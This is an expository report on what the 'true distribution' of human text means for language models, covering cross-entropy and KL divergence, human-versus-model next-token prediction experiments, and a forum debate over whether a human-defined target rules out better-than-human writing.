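# Defining the "true distribution" of human text without ruling out better-than-human writing

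## Language models, distributions of text, and two ways to score them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Researchers often describe it as an approximation to the "true distribution" of human text, an imaginary catalogue of everything people might write, with a probability for each entry. On a literal reading, using that distribution as the standard seems to rule out writing better than humans, since people in general cannot fail to write the way people write. Whether it does depends on what we score, which can be either the probabilities a model gives to text somebody else wrote or the text the model itself produces.

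### From tokens to whole texts

*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but one of the book's examples, a twelve-word German title by Einstein, splits into 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, that is about 50,000 probabilities at each step.

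The chain rule of probability turns these next-token probabilities into a probability for a whole text. If $Q$ is the model distribution (the probabilities a language model assigns to texts) and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens, then

$$Q(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}Q(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}).$$

In the textbook's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. After "all" is added, it gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The example ends there, but suppose the model then gives "fish" a probability of 0.8. The probability of the three-token continuation "all the fish" is 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.8, or about 0.27. The chain rule is exact, so a model that gives next-token probabilities also gives a probability for every text, however long.

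Those probabilities shrink quickly as a text gets longer. Jurafsky and Martin calculate a probability of 0.000031 for "I want English food" under a very simple model built from queries to a restaurant information system. The probability is low because the sentence is one of a great many things a person might have typed, not because anything is wrong with it. Any particular thousand-word article will have a far smaller probability under any sensible model, whether the article is good or bad.

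### The collection and the source behind it

The most obvious distribution of human text is the empirical distribution, which gives each text a probability equal to its share of a collection. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy collection of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The empirical distribution gives each of these a probability of one third and every other sentence zero, including "I am ham" and the best sentence that anyone will write tomorrow.

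A bigger collection doesn't help. Even the whole web is too small for counting entire sentences, as the textbook points out, because people keep inventing new ones. An original article finished this morning appears nowhere in last year's collection, so its empirical probability is zero, the same as that of a thousand words of random typing. The standard scores use logarithms of probabilities, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so both texts receive the same infinitely bad score and the empirical distribution cannot rank them. Nobody would want a model that matched this distribution exactly, because it could only copy. The textbook's Shakespeare model comes close to doing that. It chooses each word by looking at the previous three, and its corpus has fewer than 900,000 words, in which only six different continuations follow "It cannot be". One of its outputs is "It cannot be but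 so", a line from *King John*.

People therefore use a second, idealised distribution. They treat the collection as a finite sample from a source that could have produced other texts, and they hold that a model should match that source's probabilities. These probabilities make up the target distribution, $P$. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) uses its usual name, the "true distribution". Under $P$, the new article has a tiny but positive probability, and the random typing has a far smaller one. Defining $P$ as whatever humans write makes it a human-defined target, which causes the problem this report addresses.

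Nobody can look up a value of $P$, and some people doubt that it exists. But researchers can sample from it, or at least act as if they can. They hold some human text back from training, check how much probability each model gives it, and judge the model that gives it more to be better. If the text leaks into the training data, the comparison is invalid, because the model may have memorised it.

### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and perplexity

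Suppose that humans only ever write three texts, A, B and C, and that they write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cross-entropy of a model $Q$ against this target is

$$H(P,Q)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x).$$

Each term $-\log_2 Q(x)$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode text $x$. The higher the probability the model gave $x$, the fewer bits it needs. The sum averages these lengths over the texts humans write, weighted by how often they write each one, and a lower sum is better.

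The best possible predictor is the one with $Q=P$. Its cross-entropy is called the entropy of the target, $H(P)$, and for the three texts it comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 1.485 bits. Any other predictor needs more, and the excess is the KL divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad H(P,Q)=H(P)+D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Perplexity is two to the power of the cross-entropy, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the predictor is choosing among.

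| Predictor | Q(A) | Q(B) | Q(C) | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.485 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Equal probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Too confident in A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.618 | 0.13 | 3.07 |
| Certain of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

For long texts, researchers divide the bits by the number of tokens before converting to perplexity, since otherwise longer texts would look worse just for being long. The continuation "all the fish" takes 1.88 bits, or 0.63 bits per token, which is a perplexity of about 1.55. Perplexity is much higher on real text. Jurafsky and Martin report results for three simple models of the *Wall Street Journal*, tested on 1.5 million words that were not in the training data. A model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962, one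 that uses the previous word has 170, and one that uses the previous two has 109. Such figures are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary, because splitting text into smaller pieces gives a model more tokens to predict and makes each one easier.

No predictor, human or machine, can average fewer than 1.485 bits on the three texts, because that is the entropy of the target. The textbook says at one point that a perfect language model would give every next word a probability of 1, which could be true only if the target had no uncertainty. A model could still predict much better than people, because nothing guarantees that people are close to this limit.

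### Where the floor lies for English

The idea that English has such a floor comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who treated the language as a random source with a measurable entropy. His 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a way to estimate that entropy by having people guess the next letter of a passage. The subject sees the text up to some point, guesses, learns the right answer and goes on. In one run the subject got 89 of 129 letters right. In a longer version the subject kept guessing each letter until correct, and Shannon converted the number of guesses into bounds on the entropy. With about 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

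Shannon used people's guesses to estimate the entropy of English, but the quantity he wanted belonged to an ideal predictor. He acknowledged that his proof of the lower bound holds only for ideal prediction, and he relied on rough calculations to argue that human errors did not invalidate the bound. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, objected that bounds from guessing do not converge to the true entropy except in degenerate cases, and had their subjects bet on the next symbol instead. Shannon also warned that over longer stretches the figures become erratic and depend more on the type of text, which is some reason to doubt that English has a single entropy.

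Language models can now do the same prediction task with far more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models on web text in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. At 100 characters of context, the models' scores fell within Shannon's bounds, and they kept improving slowly out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off. This trend is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, but the decay is very slow and the data are not enough to confirm or refute the conjecture.

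All such scores are upper bounds on the entropy of the text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives an estimate of 2.56 nats per token for one corpus. A nat is the unit based on natural logarithms, and 2.56 nats is about 3.7 bits, or a perplexity of about 13. Part of that number is real uncertainty in the text and part is the model's own error. We can separate the two by subtraction in the toy case, where $P$ is known, but with real text we can observe only their sum.

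Comparing a model's score with the uncertainty that its own probabilities imply does not get around this, because the two can agree even when the model's distribution is wrong. Scheibner and colleagues found close agreement at long contexts for three of their four models. This is what one would see if the models were very close to the true distribution, but they caution that other explanations are possible. For the toy target, for example, the predictor with equal probabilities has the wrong distribution, yet its implied uncertainty and its score are both 1.585 bits.

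### Predicting text and producing it

Everything so far concerns prediction, which means assigning probabilities to text that someone else wrote. Generation means producing new text, usually by sampling. The program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. The same $Q$ is used for both tasks, but a good score at one does not guarantee a good score at the other.

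A model can have a bad cross-entropy and still write plausible text. The predictor in the table that is certain of A has an infinite cross-entropy, because humans sometimes write B. But when it generates text, it always produces A, which is what humans write most often. A reader could find no fault with one sample, but would notice the repetition after seeing a hundred.

The opposite failure is also possible. A model could copy the target almost perfectly but give 3% of its probability to a piece of gibberish that no human would ever write, leaving 0.485, 0.291 and 0.194 for A, B and C. Its KL divergence would be only 0.04 bits, less than half that of the predictor with equal probabilities. It would be an excellent predictor, but it would produce gibberish three times in a hundred when used to write.

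Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence reveals this difference. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ averages over what humans write, so it penalises a model heavily for leaving out human texts and only lightly for adding inhuman ones. $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ averages over what the model writes, so it does the reverse. The model that is certain of A scores infinity on $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ and 1 bit on $D(Q\,\|\,P)$. The model with the gibberish scores 0.04 bits on $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ and infinity on $D(Q\,\|\,P)$. Ordinary training on next-token prediction minimises an estimate of the cross-entropy, and so in effect minimises $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is much harder to measure on real text because it requires the value of $P$ for texts the model generates.

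Of the three newspaper models, the one that looks at the two previous words was by far the best predictor, but a sample from a model of that kind, which begins "They also point to ninety nine point six billion dollars", is incoherent. Jurafsky and Martin say that better perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task, though the two usually improve together.

### Better than which humans

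"Superhuman" means better than humans on some stated measure, and whether a model qualifies can depend on whether it is compared with one person, the best person, or people as a group. Shlegeris and colleagues give figures for all three on one measure, the share of next tokens that a player guesses correctly at the first attempt. Their average participant scored 29%, and GPT-Neo-125M, a small model by recent standards, beat every participant. For people as a group, they cite an earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time on a podcast transcript, against 36% for GPT-2. The transcript is a different and smaller body of text, so the 28% and the 29% are not directly comparable.

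A group can also mean everyone whose writing makes up $P$. Under a human-defined target, this group matches $P$ perfectly because $P$ is defined by its output. No single member has this advantage. Suppose that in the three-text world, half of the authors always write A, 30% always write B and 20% always write C. Together, the authors have a KL divergence of zero from the target. Any one of them, taken alone as a model of human writing, has an infinite KL divergence, like the program that is certain of A. A claim that humans are unbeatable at matching human text may therefore be true of the population but far from true of each person in it. This distinction came up in a 2022 forum exchange about the guessing experiment.

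## The game of guessing the next token

A comparison commonly cited in 2022 used an unmeasured figure for human performance to show that people predict text far better than GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. The comparison came from a slide by Steve Omohundro, which gave people a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. Omohundro took the 12 from Shen and colleagues, who in 2017 had asked people to rate how human various sentences sounded. They fitted a curve relating the perplexity of some early language models to these ratings, then extended it far beyond the best model to estimate human perplexity. The 12 therefore reflects how good human writing sounds, and is poor evidence of how well people predict text.

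Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan, then at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, ran two games to compare humans and language models directly. They described the results in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. Euan McLean later adapted the post into the journal paper, published in 2024.

### One guess per token

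Sixty people played the first game and were paid $30 an hour. Some were Redwood staff and advisers, and the others belonged to a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. The website showed each player a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and the player entered the token that seemed most likely to come next. The site then revealed the right answer and moved on to the following token. Players made 18,530 guesses, with an average accuracy of 29%. In the journal version, Shlegeris and colleagues report 56% accuracy for GPT-3 on the same text, whereas the 2022 post gave 49%.

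In this game, only the word the writer happened to use counts as correct. One commenter who tried it guessed "deserved" where the writer had "earned", and "drive" where the writer had "dedication". Both guesses counted as wrong, even though they show a good grasp of the sentence.

Practice didn't help much, at least over a few hours. Seven players each spent roughly five hours making more than 500 guesses, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

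Players also had to guess in tokens, and few people know where GPT-2's vocabulary splits a word or attaches a space. The site prevented players from entering invalid tokens, and the researchers left out the 6.3% of cases in which the answer was a token nobody could enter, such as a line break. For the journal version, they also rescored the game on whole-word tokens alone, which make up 62% of the text, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably. Tokenisation may not explain all of the change, because the filter also removes many rare names, and models have learned far more of those than people have.

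The training data for GPT-Neo-125M, the smallest model in the journal version of this game, may have included some of the test pages. But when the researchers tested the model on its own training collection, it guessed 48.1% of tokens correctly, against 48.3% on passages held back from training, so memorisation can't account for much of its lead.

### From two-way choices to a perplexity

Next-token training rewards a model for assigning good probabilities, and a player's first guess reveals very little about the player's probabilities. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens at every step, so in the second game players compared two tokens at a time. The site showed a prompt of up to 120 tokens from a web page, followed by the token that really came next and one from GPT-2-small, a 117-million-parameter model. The player then estimated the probability that a given candidate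 was the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%. Fifty-four people took part. The researchers report 1,640 comparisons from the 30 who finished a set, of whom 19 answered 40 questions and 11 answered 80.

To see how such answers yield a perplexity, suppose a text begins "So long and thanks for all the", the writer's next word is "help", and only three words are possible. The second column shows the player's own probabilities.

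| Word | Player's probability | Ratio to "help" | GPT-2-small's probability | Ratio divided by GPT-2-small's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.17 |
| support | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5 |
| help | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Asked to choose between "fish" and "help", the player should give "fish" 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. From that answer, we can work back to the ratio of 2.5. Let $h(x\mid c)$ be the player's probability for token $x$ after context $c$, and let $y$ be the true token. The player's probabilities add up to 1, so

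$$\sum_x \frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}=\frac{1}{h(y\mid c)}.$$

Here the ratios add up to 5, so the player must have given "help" a probability of one fifth. The researchers can learn this without asking how likely "help" is, which would give away the answer.

With a real vocabulary, the sum has about 50,000 terms, nearly all of them tiny. The researchers estimated it from a sample. They drew candidates from GPT-2-small, which mostly produces likely tokens, and divided each ratio by $g(x\mid c)$, the probability that GPT-2-small gives the token. The division compensates for the fact that some tokens come up more often than others:

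$$h(y\mid c)\approx\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h(x_i\mid c)/h(y\mid c)}{g(x_i\mid c)}\right)^{-1}.$$

In the example, the average of the last column, weighted by how often each word comes up, is 0.6 × 4.17 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10, which is 5 again. A probability of one fifth gives a loss of 2.32 bits. Averaging these losses over many prompts gives a cross-entropy, from which perplexity can be calculated. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged the difference between the human loss and GPT-2-small's loss on the same prompts, then added GPT-2-small's known average loss. They also pooled everyone's answers as though all players shared one set of probabilities, an assumption they called dubious.

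Players know that the wrong candidate comes from a language model. A player who believes that GPT-2-small imitates web text perfectly should therefore answer 50% every time, since the real and generated tokens would be impossible to tell apart, and such answers would reveal nothing about $h$. To address this, the researchers took the usual logarithmic score for the probability that the player gave to the correct token and multiplied it by $g$ of that token.

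This works because the unwanted information about GPT-2-small cancels. For candidates $x$ and $y$, the probability the player assigns to $x$ being the real one is proportional to $h(x)g(y)$, because in that case the writer produced $x$ and GPT-2-small produced $y$. Multiplying by the weight $g(x)$ gives $h(x)g(x)g(y)$. For $y$, the same steps give $h(y)g(x)g(y)$. Both contain the factor $g(x)g(y)$, so the answer with the highest expected reward is $h(x)/(h(x)+h(y))$, whatever the player believes about GPT-2-small.

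In the 2022 post, people did worse than every model tested, including a two-layer toy model. In the journal version, the researchers claim only that people are worse than GPT-2-small at giving calibrated estimates of how likely one token is relative to another. The human perplexity was above the range of 7 to 60 per token that Shannon's bounds imply, although Matthew Barnett pointed out in the comments that the result is consistent with Cover and King's higher figure.

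### Errors in both directions

A player can know which token is more likely and still score badly by choosing 90% where 99% was right. One commenter scored 747 points on the 40-question set, compared with −55 for the two-layer model, 755 for a 12-layer model and 866 for a 24-layer one, and blamed most of the lost points on this kind of mistake. The commenter thought a skilled forecaster with poor English would beat a brilliant reader with average calibration. The human perplexity therefore partly measures how well people estimate probabilities.

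The 11 options made this worse. If a player is sure of the right token and chooses the most extreme option, 99 to 1, against each of the 50,000 others, the full sum of ratios is about 506, which implies that the player gave the right token a probability of only 0.2%. The actual effect was smaller because few of those unlikely tokens came up in the game. Rounding everyone's answers more coarsely hurt the models' results a lot but the people's very little, which suggests that players gained little from the finer options.

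Another error makes the players' scores look better than they are. The sum depends heavily on rare candidates with very large ratios, which a small sample usually misses. The sum is then too low, so the implied probability of the right token is too high and the perplexity is too low. When the researchers tested the method on models whose true scores they knew, it was off by up to half a bit with about 40 samples per prompt. The human estimates used about 10. They also relied on only 120 pairs of a prompt and a true next token, so a few odd ones could affect the result.

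Human perplexity stayed above the models' when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random half of the players. The conclusion also held when they kept only the 84 of the 120 cases in which the right token was a whole word.

After the journal's reviewers asked for these extra analyses, Roger returned to the forum thread and wrote that the original results were "slightly overstated", and that unfamiliar tokens were a big reason for the poor human scores. He had changed his mind, particularly about the comparison with GPT-2-small, but he remained confident that people do much worse than even the smallest models that anyone uses in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B. His view is reasonable given the results of both games. They don't provide a trustworthy estimate of human perplexity, but their flaws are too small to explain GPT-3's lead over people in the guessing game.

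### The player and the brain

The longest argument in the comments was over whether the game tests people's real predictive ability. One commenter held that the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next, so its language areas must contain something like next-word probabilities. This is a version of a theory called predictive coding, which *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes as a close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction. But someone playing a web game can't read those probabilities directly. They have to look at a screen, reason consciously about the options and move a mouse, all with very little practice. The commenter compared this to connecting GPT-3 to a camera and a robot body and making it play through the same website. GPT-3 would do terribly, but that wouldn't show that it is bad at predicting text.

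Another commenter replied that one could say the same of any contest between people and machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at Go, would also have struggled if it had had to recognise the board through a camera and pick up the stones, yet people call it superhuman at Go. The first commenter answered that Go professionals have trained for years, whereas the token players had trained for a few hours at most, and that people care about Go for its own sake but not about token prediction. The point about training is a good one, because the best human score after years of practice is unknown, and five hours of play by seven players, with no improvement, is too little to establish it.

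The first commenter also argued that people read, write and do mathematics better than GPT-3 did, so if those skills grow out of prediction, the brain must be better at prediction too. This doesn't follow because, as another participant suggested, people may be much better at the parts of prediction that matter to them, such as working out what a speaker means, and much worse at guessing which of several synonyms comes next. The player who guessed "deserved" for "earned" understood the sentence but chose the wrong word, and perplexity puts a lot of weight on choices between synonyms.

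Psychologists can study readers' expectations without asking for guesses, because people read predictable words faster. They record how long a reader spends on each word, by tracking eye movements or by having the reader press a key to reveal the next word. They then check how well the times match a model's surprisal for each word, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave that word.

For years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2026) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relationship reversed from about 2022. They compared a wide range of models with two sets of reading times, one for stories and expository articles and the other for newspaper editorials. In both, the match improved as models got better at prediction, peaked, and then declined. They argue that the match declined because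 current models predict upcoming words much better than readers can.

They attribute this mainly to memory. A model is likely to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. They cite an earlier analysis in which such names surprised readers much more than the models' probabilities implied, and the mismatch was worse for larger models. A typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Models also have perfect access to the earlier words in a text. When researchers gave people and models texts with a repeated passage, the models assigned probabilities near 1 to the repeated words, and the people could not predict them nearly as well.

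Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary, since most of the reading data come from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. A bad match with reading times also doesn't show by itself whether models or readers predict better. Still, the reversal counts somewhat against the idea that the brain contains a hidden predictor as good as the large models. If it did, and reading speed depended on it, models should match reading times better as they approach its accuracy. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) draws a related lesson from the reversal, that training a model to predict words better doesn't necessarily bring it closer to human prediction.

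The commenter was right, though, that explicit guesses miss part of what readers expect. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, tested this with the cloze task, in which many people supply the next word of a sentence and the share who give a word serves as its probability. They compared these shares with the probabilities from the small version of GPT-2. On four of six measures of reading time, GPT-2's probabilities predicted how people read better than the shares did, and adding the shares to GPT-2's probabilities did not improve the predictions. Part of the reason is that few people answer for each word. One of the collections has about 40 answers per word, so a word with a 1% chance will usually get a share of zero, the same as an absurd word.

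Cloze answers can also serve as the prediction target. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answer was "hive", while the models shown ranked "swarm" first. Larger models ranked the human answers more accurately, the opposite of the trend for reading times. But even the best model assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people had given. All the models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

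This experiment scores predictions against readers' guesses instead of the writer's words. Models beat people at predicting the writer's words, but a large enough pool of readers matches readers' guesses perfectly by definition, and the models that Jacobs and Grobol tested fall well short of that.

### Why human text sets no human limit on prediction

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that we should expect that a program could learn from human text to predict that text better than any human, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He asks us to imagine a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. One line might read "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor is given the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next.

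Suppose every line uses two different two-digit primes, with the smaller one first. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a predictor that ignored the product and treated them all as equally likely would need $\log_2 21$, or about 4.4 bits, for "89". A predictor that can factor needs 0 bits, because 8,633 is the product of only one pair of primes. No predictor can be certain of the product in advance, because nobody can foresee which primes the writer will pick. But once the product is written, the target distribution gives "89" a probability of 1. With primes hundreds of digits long, the probability would still be 1, but no known method could find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

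Defining the target as whatever humans write doesn't make any human good at predicting it. Someone who can multiply wrote each line of the list, but the target's probabilities contain the answers to problems that no person can solve.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. A scientist reports how an experiment turned out, but a predictor has to anticipate the outcome. Someone may spend an hour on a rap battle that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. A person can easily invent a nonsense word, but a predictor would need to know that person extremely well to give the word a decent probability. A predictor also doesn't need to be prone to a mistake to predict that somebody will make it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same idea against the common belief that the smartest human authors set a limit on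 what a model can learn from their text.

Yudkowsky went further and called it a mathematical truth that the training task of models like GPT-4 is harder than being a human. Several critics on the forum accepted that there is no ceiling but rejected this ranking. They objected that being a human has no fixed standard of success, and that cleverer people do better at it too. To compare two tasks, one has to say how well each must be done. Predicting the signals from your own retina well enough to live a normal life is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but mostly because the standard is lower, since predicting either one perfectly would be hopelessly hard.

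Yudkowsky replied that he was arguing against the belief that human training data caps models at human ability. A defender of the post gave a more careful version of the surviving argument, which is that training on text prediction continues to reward improvement after a model passes human level. This is enough to refute the cap, but it doesn't show how far any particular model will get, since a score that is possible in principle may be out of reach for every system anyone builds.

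Some people accept all this and still expect models that learn by emulating human writing to level off near human ability. They mean the abilities that show up in what a model writes, such as explaining physics. As a model improves, its explanations come to resemble those of better physicists. Once they are as good as the best explanations people write, the model has little left to learn from emulation, and progress from this source should slow down. Supporters of this view think that going much further takes other methods, such as additional training towards a measure of success, or software that breaks a problem into steps and calls the model on each. They don't deny that a model may do some superhuman things, and they exempt skills that belong to the learning process itself, such as spotting patterns.

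Much of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because he is talking about prediction and they are talking mostly about writing. A model could predict physics papers better than any physicist and, when asked for one, produce what a good physicist would have written. The two sides do disagree about whether the abilities behind superhuman prediction can be used for other things. Recent models are not a clean test of this. As a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post pointed out, developers also train them on synthetic data and human feedback, so the question of a model trained only on human text is theoretical.

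The distinction between predicting and writing is sometimes unclear, as the list of primes shows. A person adding a line to the list picks the primes and then multiplies them. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the product before the primes. To write such lists with the same probabilities as people do, it would have to factor each product it had just written, even though the finished page would look like the work of somebody who can multiply.

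## The dispute over whole articles and what the human-defined target rules out

Commenters on *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* had a second argument about the experiment, over whether next-token prediction was the right thing to measure. Matthew Barnett, who had also pointed out the agreement with Cover and King, thought people were still better than models at producing whole articles. His main opponent, who calls himself Rohin in the thread, is almost certainly Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind.

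### The exchange

Barnett began by proposing a different test of human-level language modelling, in which a judge tries to tell long generated passages from real ones. A model that passed could replace human writers. The researchers replied that they had wanted to compare people and models at the task the models train on. They added that a model such as GPT-2-small can predict text better than people while writing much worse, although Roger later said he was no longer confident about that particular model.

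Barnett accepted that the experiment suited its purpose, but he objected to the post's claim that language models are "wildly superhuman at language modeling". He imagined a robot that learns to play tennis by emulating human players. Most people, he said, would consider it human-level when it could play as well as a human, not when it could predict an expert's next muscle movement better than humans could.

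The researchers thought "language modeling" was a reasonable name for learning a probabilistic model of language, since some language models, such as Google's BERT, can't really generate text. They also had a practical reason to care about prediction. A model that predicts text far better than people do may rely on concepts that people don't have, which would make its inner workings harder to understand.

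Barnett replied that a language model is formally a distribution over whole sequences and that next-token prediction is just a convenient way to train one. He therefore saw performance on long sequences as the natural test. Shah answered that models would win that test too, because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Models might well be worse than people at writing novels, but he considered that a separate task, just as composing music is separate from playing it.

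This led Barnett to his central claim. If a human expert and the best model of the day each wrote an article on a non-trivial topic, he said, the expert's article would have the higher log-probability under the true distribution of internet articles. He argued that this is the distribution of what humans write, so a human's article must be fairly likely under it. He meant the distribution to include articles that nobody has written yet, and even those on imaginary other internets.

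He rejected two other ways of scoring the articles. The empirical distribution would give both a score of minus infinity, as it does any new text. If another language model estimated the probabilities, the model-written article would probably score higher. But he thought this scoring model would be biased, since it would be as bad at recognising a loss of coherence as the writing model was at avoiding one.

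Shah said that Barnett was talking about generation, whereas language modelling is about the whole distribution. Being better than a model at writing "articles written by Rohin" didn't make him better at modelling the rest of the internet. He also objected that, under the definition, no model can ever be superhuman if humans essentially never make a model's errors of coherence, because the model's articles then have a probability of zero.

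Barnett then listed his premises, including that a language model is better when the cross-entropy between the true distribution and the model is lower. He also held that human writing has a relatively high probability under the true distribution, while a current model's writing has an extremely low one. He concluded that humans are better at long sequences, even though they are worse at predicting the next token. He expected a model to predict the next character of Shah's articles better than Shah could, but to do worse than him on whole articles.

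Shah replied, "But a model can never be better than me at this task!" He argued that if the task is to sample accurately from a distribution defined as "whatever is produced by X", then X is optimal by definition and no AI system can beat it. He thought internet text was a slightly less perverse case, because everyone contributes to the target and the model only has to beat one person.

### Why nobody can beat X at being X

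Shah's claim is a theorem if "sample accurately" means having a low KL divergence from the target. The proof uses the fact that $\ln t$ is at most $t-1$, with equality only when $t=1$. Put $t=Q(x)/P(x)$ and average over the texts that humans write:

$$-D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x:\,P(x)>0}P(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{x:\,P(x)>0}P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right)=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\sum_{x:\,P(x)>0}Q(x)-1\right)\le 0.$$

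The last step holds because the probabilities in $Q$ can't add up to more than 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if both inequalities are equalities. Equality in the first means that $Q(x)=P(x)$ for every text that humans write. Those probabilities add up to 1, so $Q$ assigns probability zero to every other text, and the two distributions are the same. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the proof gives the same result for $D(Q\,\|\,P)$.

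When the target is defined as the distribution of human text, the human population has zero divergence from it in both directions, and a model can at best tie. The proof uses no facts about human ability, so it applies equally to a program that types random letters, which no model can beat at matching the distribution of the program's own output. Being optimal in this sense is therefore no evidence that humans write well.

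### One person against the population

The theorem applies to whoever produces the whole target, and no single person produces all human text. In the three-text world, people as a group write A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose one person writes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Treated as a model of everyone's writing, this person has a divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ of 0.13 bits. A program that picks each text with equal probability has a divergence of 0.10 bits. In the other direction, $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.12 bits for the person and 0.10 bits for the program. So even this crude program matches the population better than the person does in both directions.

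Real people have much larger gaps than this. Someone who writes only in English never produces any of the internet's Korean text, so the divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ from everyone's writing to theirs is infinite. Barnett conceded a version of this point, writing that a human's cross-entropy would probably be very high because people wouldn't think to give any probability to some types of text.

The reverse divergence is much kinder to individuals. Suppose that $N$ people each produce an equal share of all text, and let $P_i$ be the distribution of what person $i$ writes. The population's distribution is the average of the individual ones, so $P(x)$ is at least $P_i(x)/N$ for every text. It follows that

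$$D(P_i\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P_i(x)\log_2\frac{P_i(x)}{P(x)}\le\log_2 N.$$

In a population of eight billion, one person's articles can diverge from the population's by at most about 33 bits, however long the articles are, because that person is part of the population. This is the sound part of Barnett's argument. A model isn't part of the population, so its divergence can keep growing as the articles get longer.

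The population's advantage also comes from writing after the event. The scientist in Yudkowsky's example reports a result that a predictor has to anticipate. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) imagines a language model that learns from records of astronomical observations and discovers cycles that no human had noticed. Such a model could predict next year's entries today better than the observers could.

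### Two scores that point in opposite directions

Barnett's list of premises switches scores partway through. The premise about cross-entropy uses a score for prediction, while the premises about what humans and models write use a score for generation, which is the average of $\log_2 P(x)$ over texts drawn from $Q$.

The two scores can be far apart. Suppose a model matches $P$ exactly, except that at every token it has a 1% chance of making a slip that no human ever makes. It then gives each token of a human article 99% of the correct probability, which adds $-\log_2 0.99$, or about 0.0145 bits, per token and 14.5 bits over 1,000 tokens. This is small compared with the roughly 3,700 bits the article takes at a perplexity of 13, which is about the estimate given earlier for one corpus. The slips raise the perplexity only to about 13.1.

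When the same model writes a 1,000-token article of its own, the chance that it makes no slip is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Articles with a slip have probability zero under $P$, so the average log-probability of the model's articles under $P$ is minus infinity.

The 14.5 bits and the 0.004% are the same quantity on different scales, because $2^{-14.5}$ is about 0.00004. As a prediction loss it is trivial, but it means that almost every article the model writes is faulty. Shah and Barnett can therefore both be right about this model, because Shah is describing its predictions and Barnett its writing.

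| Chance of a slip per token | Extra bits to predict 1,000 human tokens | Share of 1,000-token texts with no slip | Share of 100,000-token texts with no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.5 | 0.004% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 1.44 | 37% | almost none |
| 0.01% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 0.014 | 99% | 37% |

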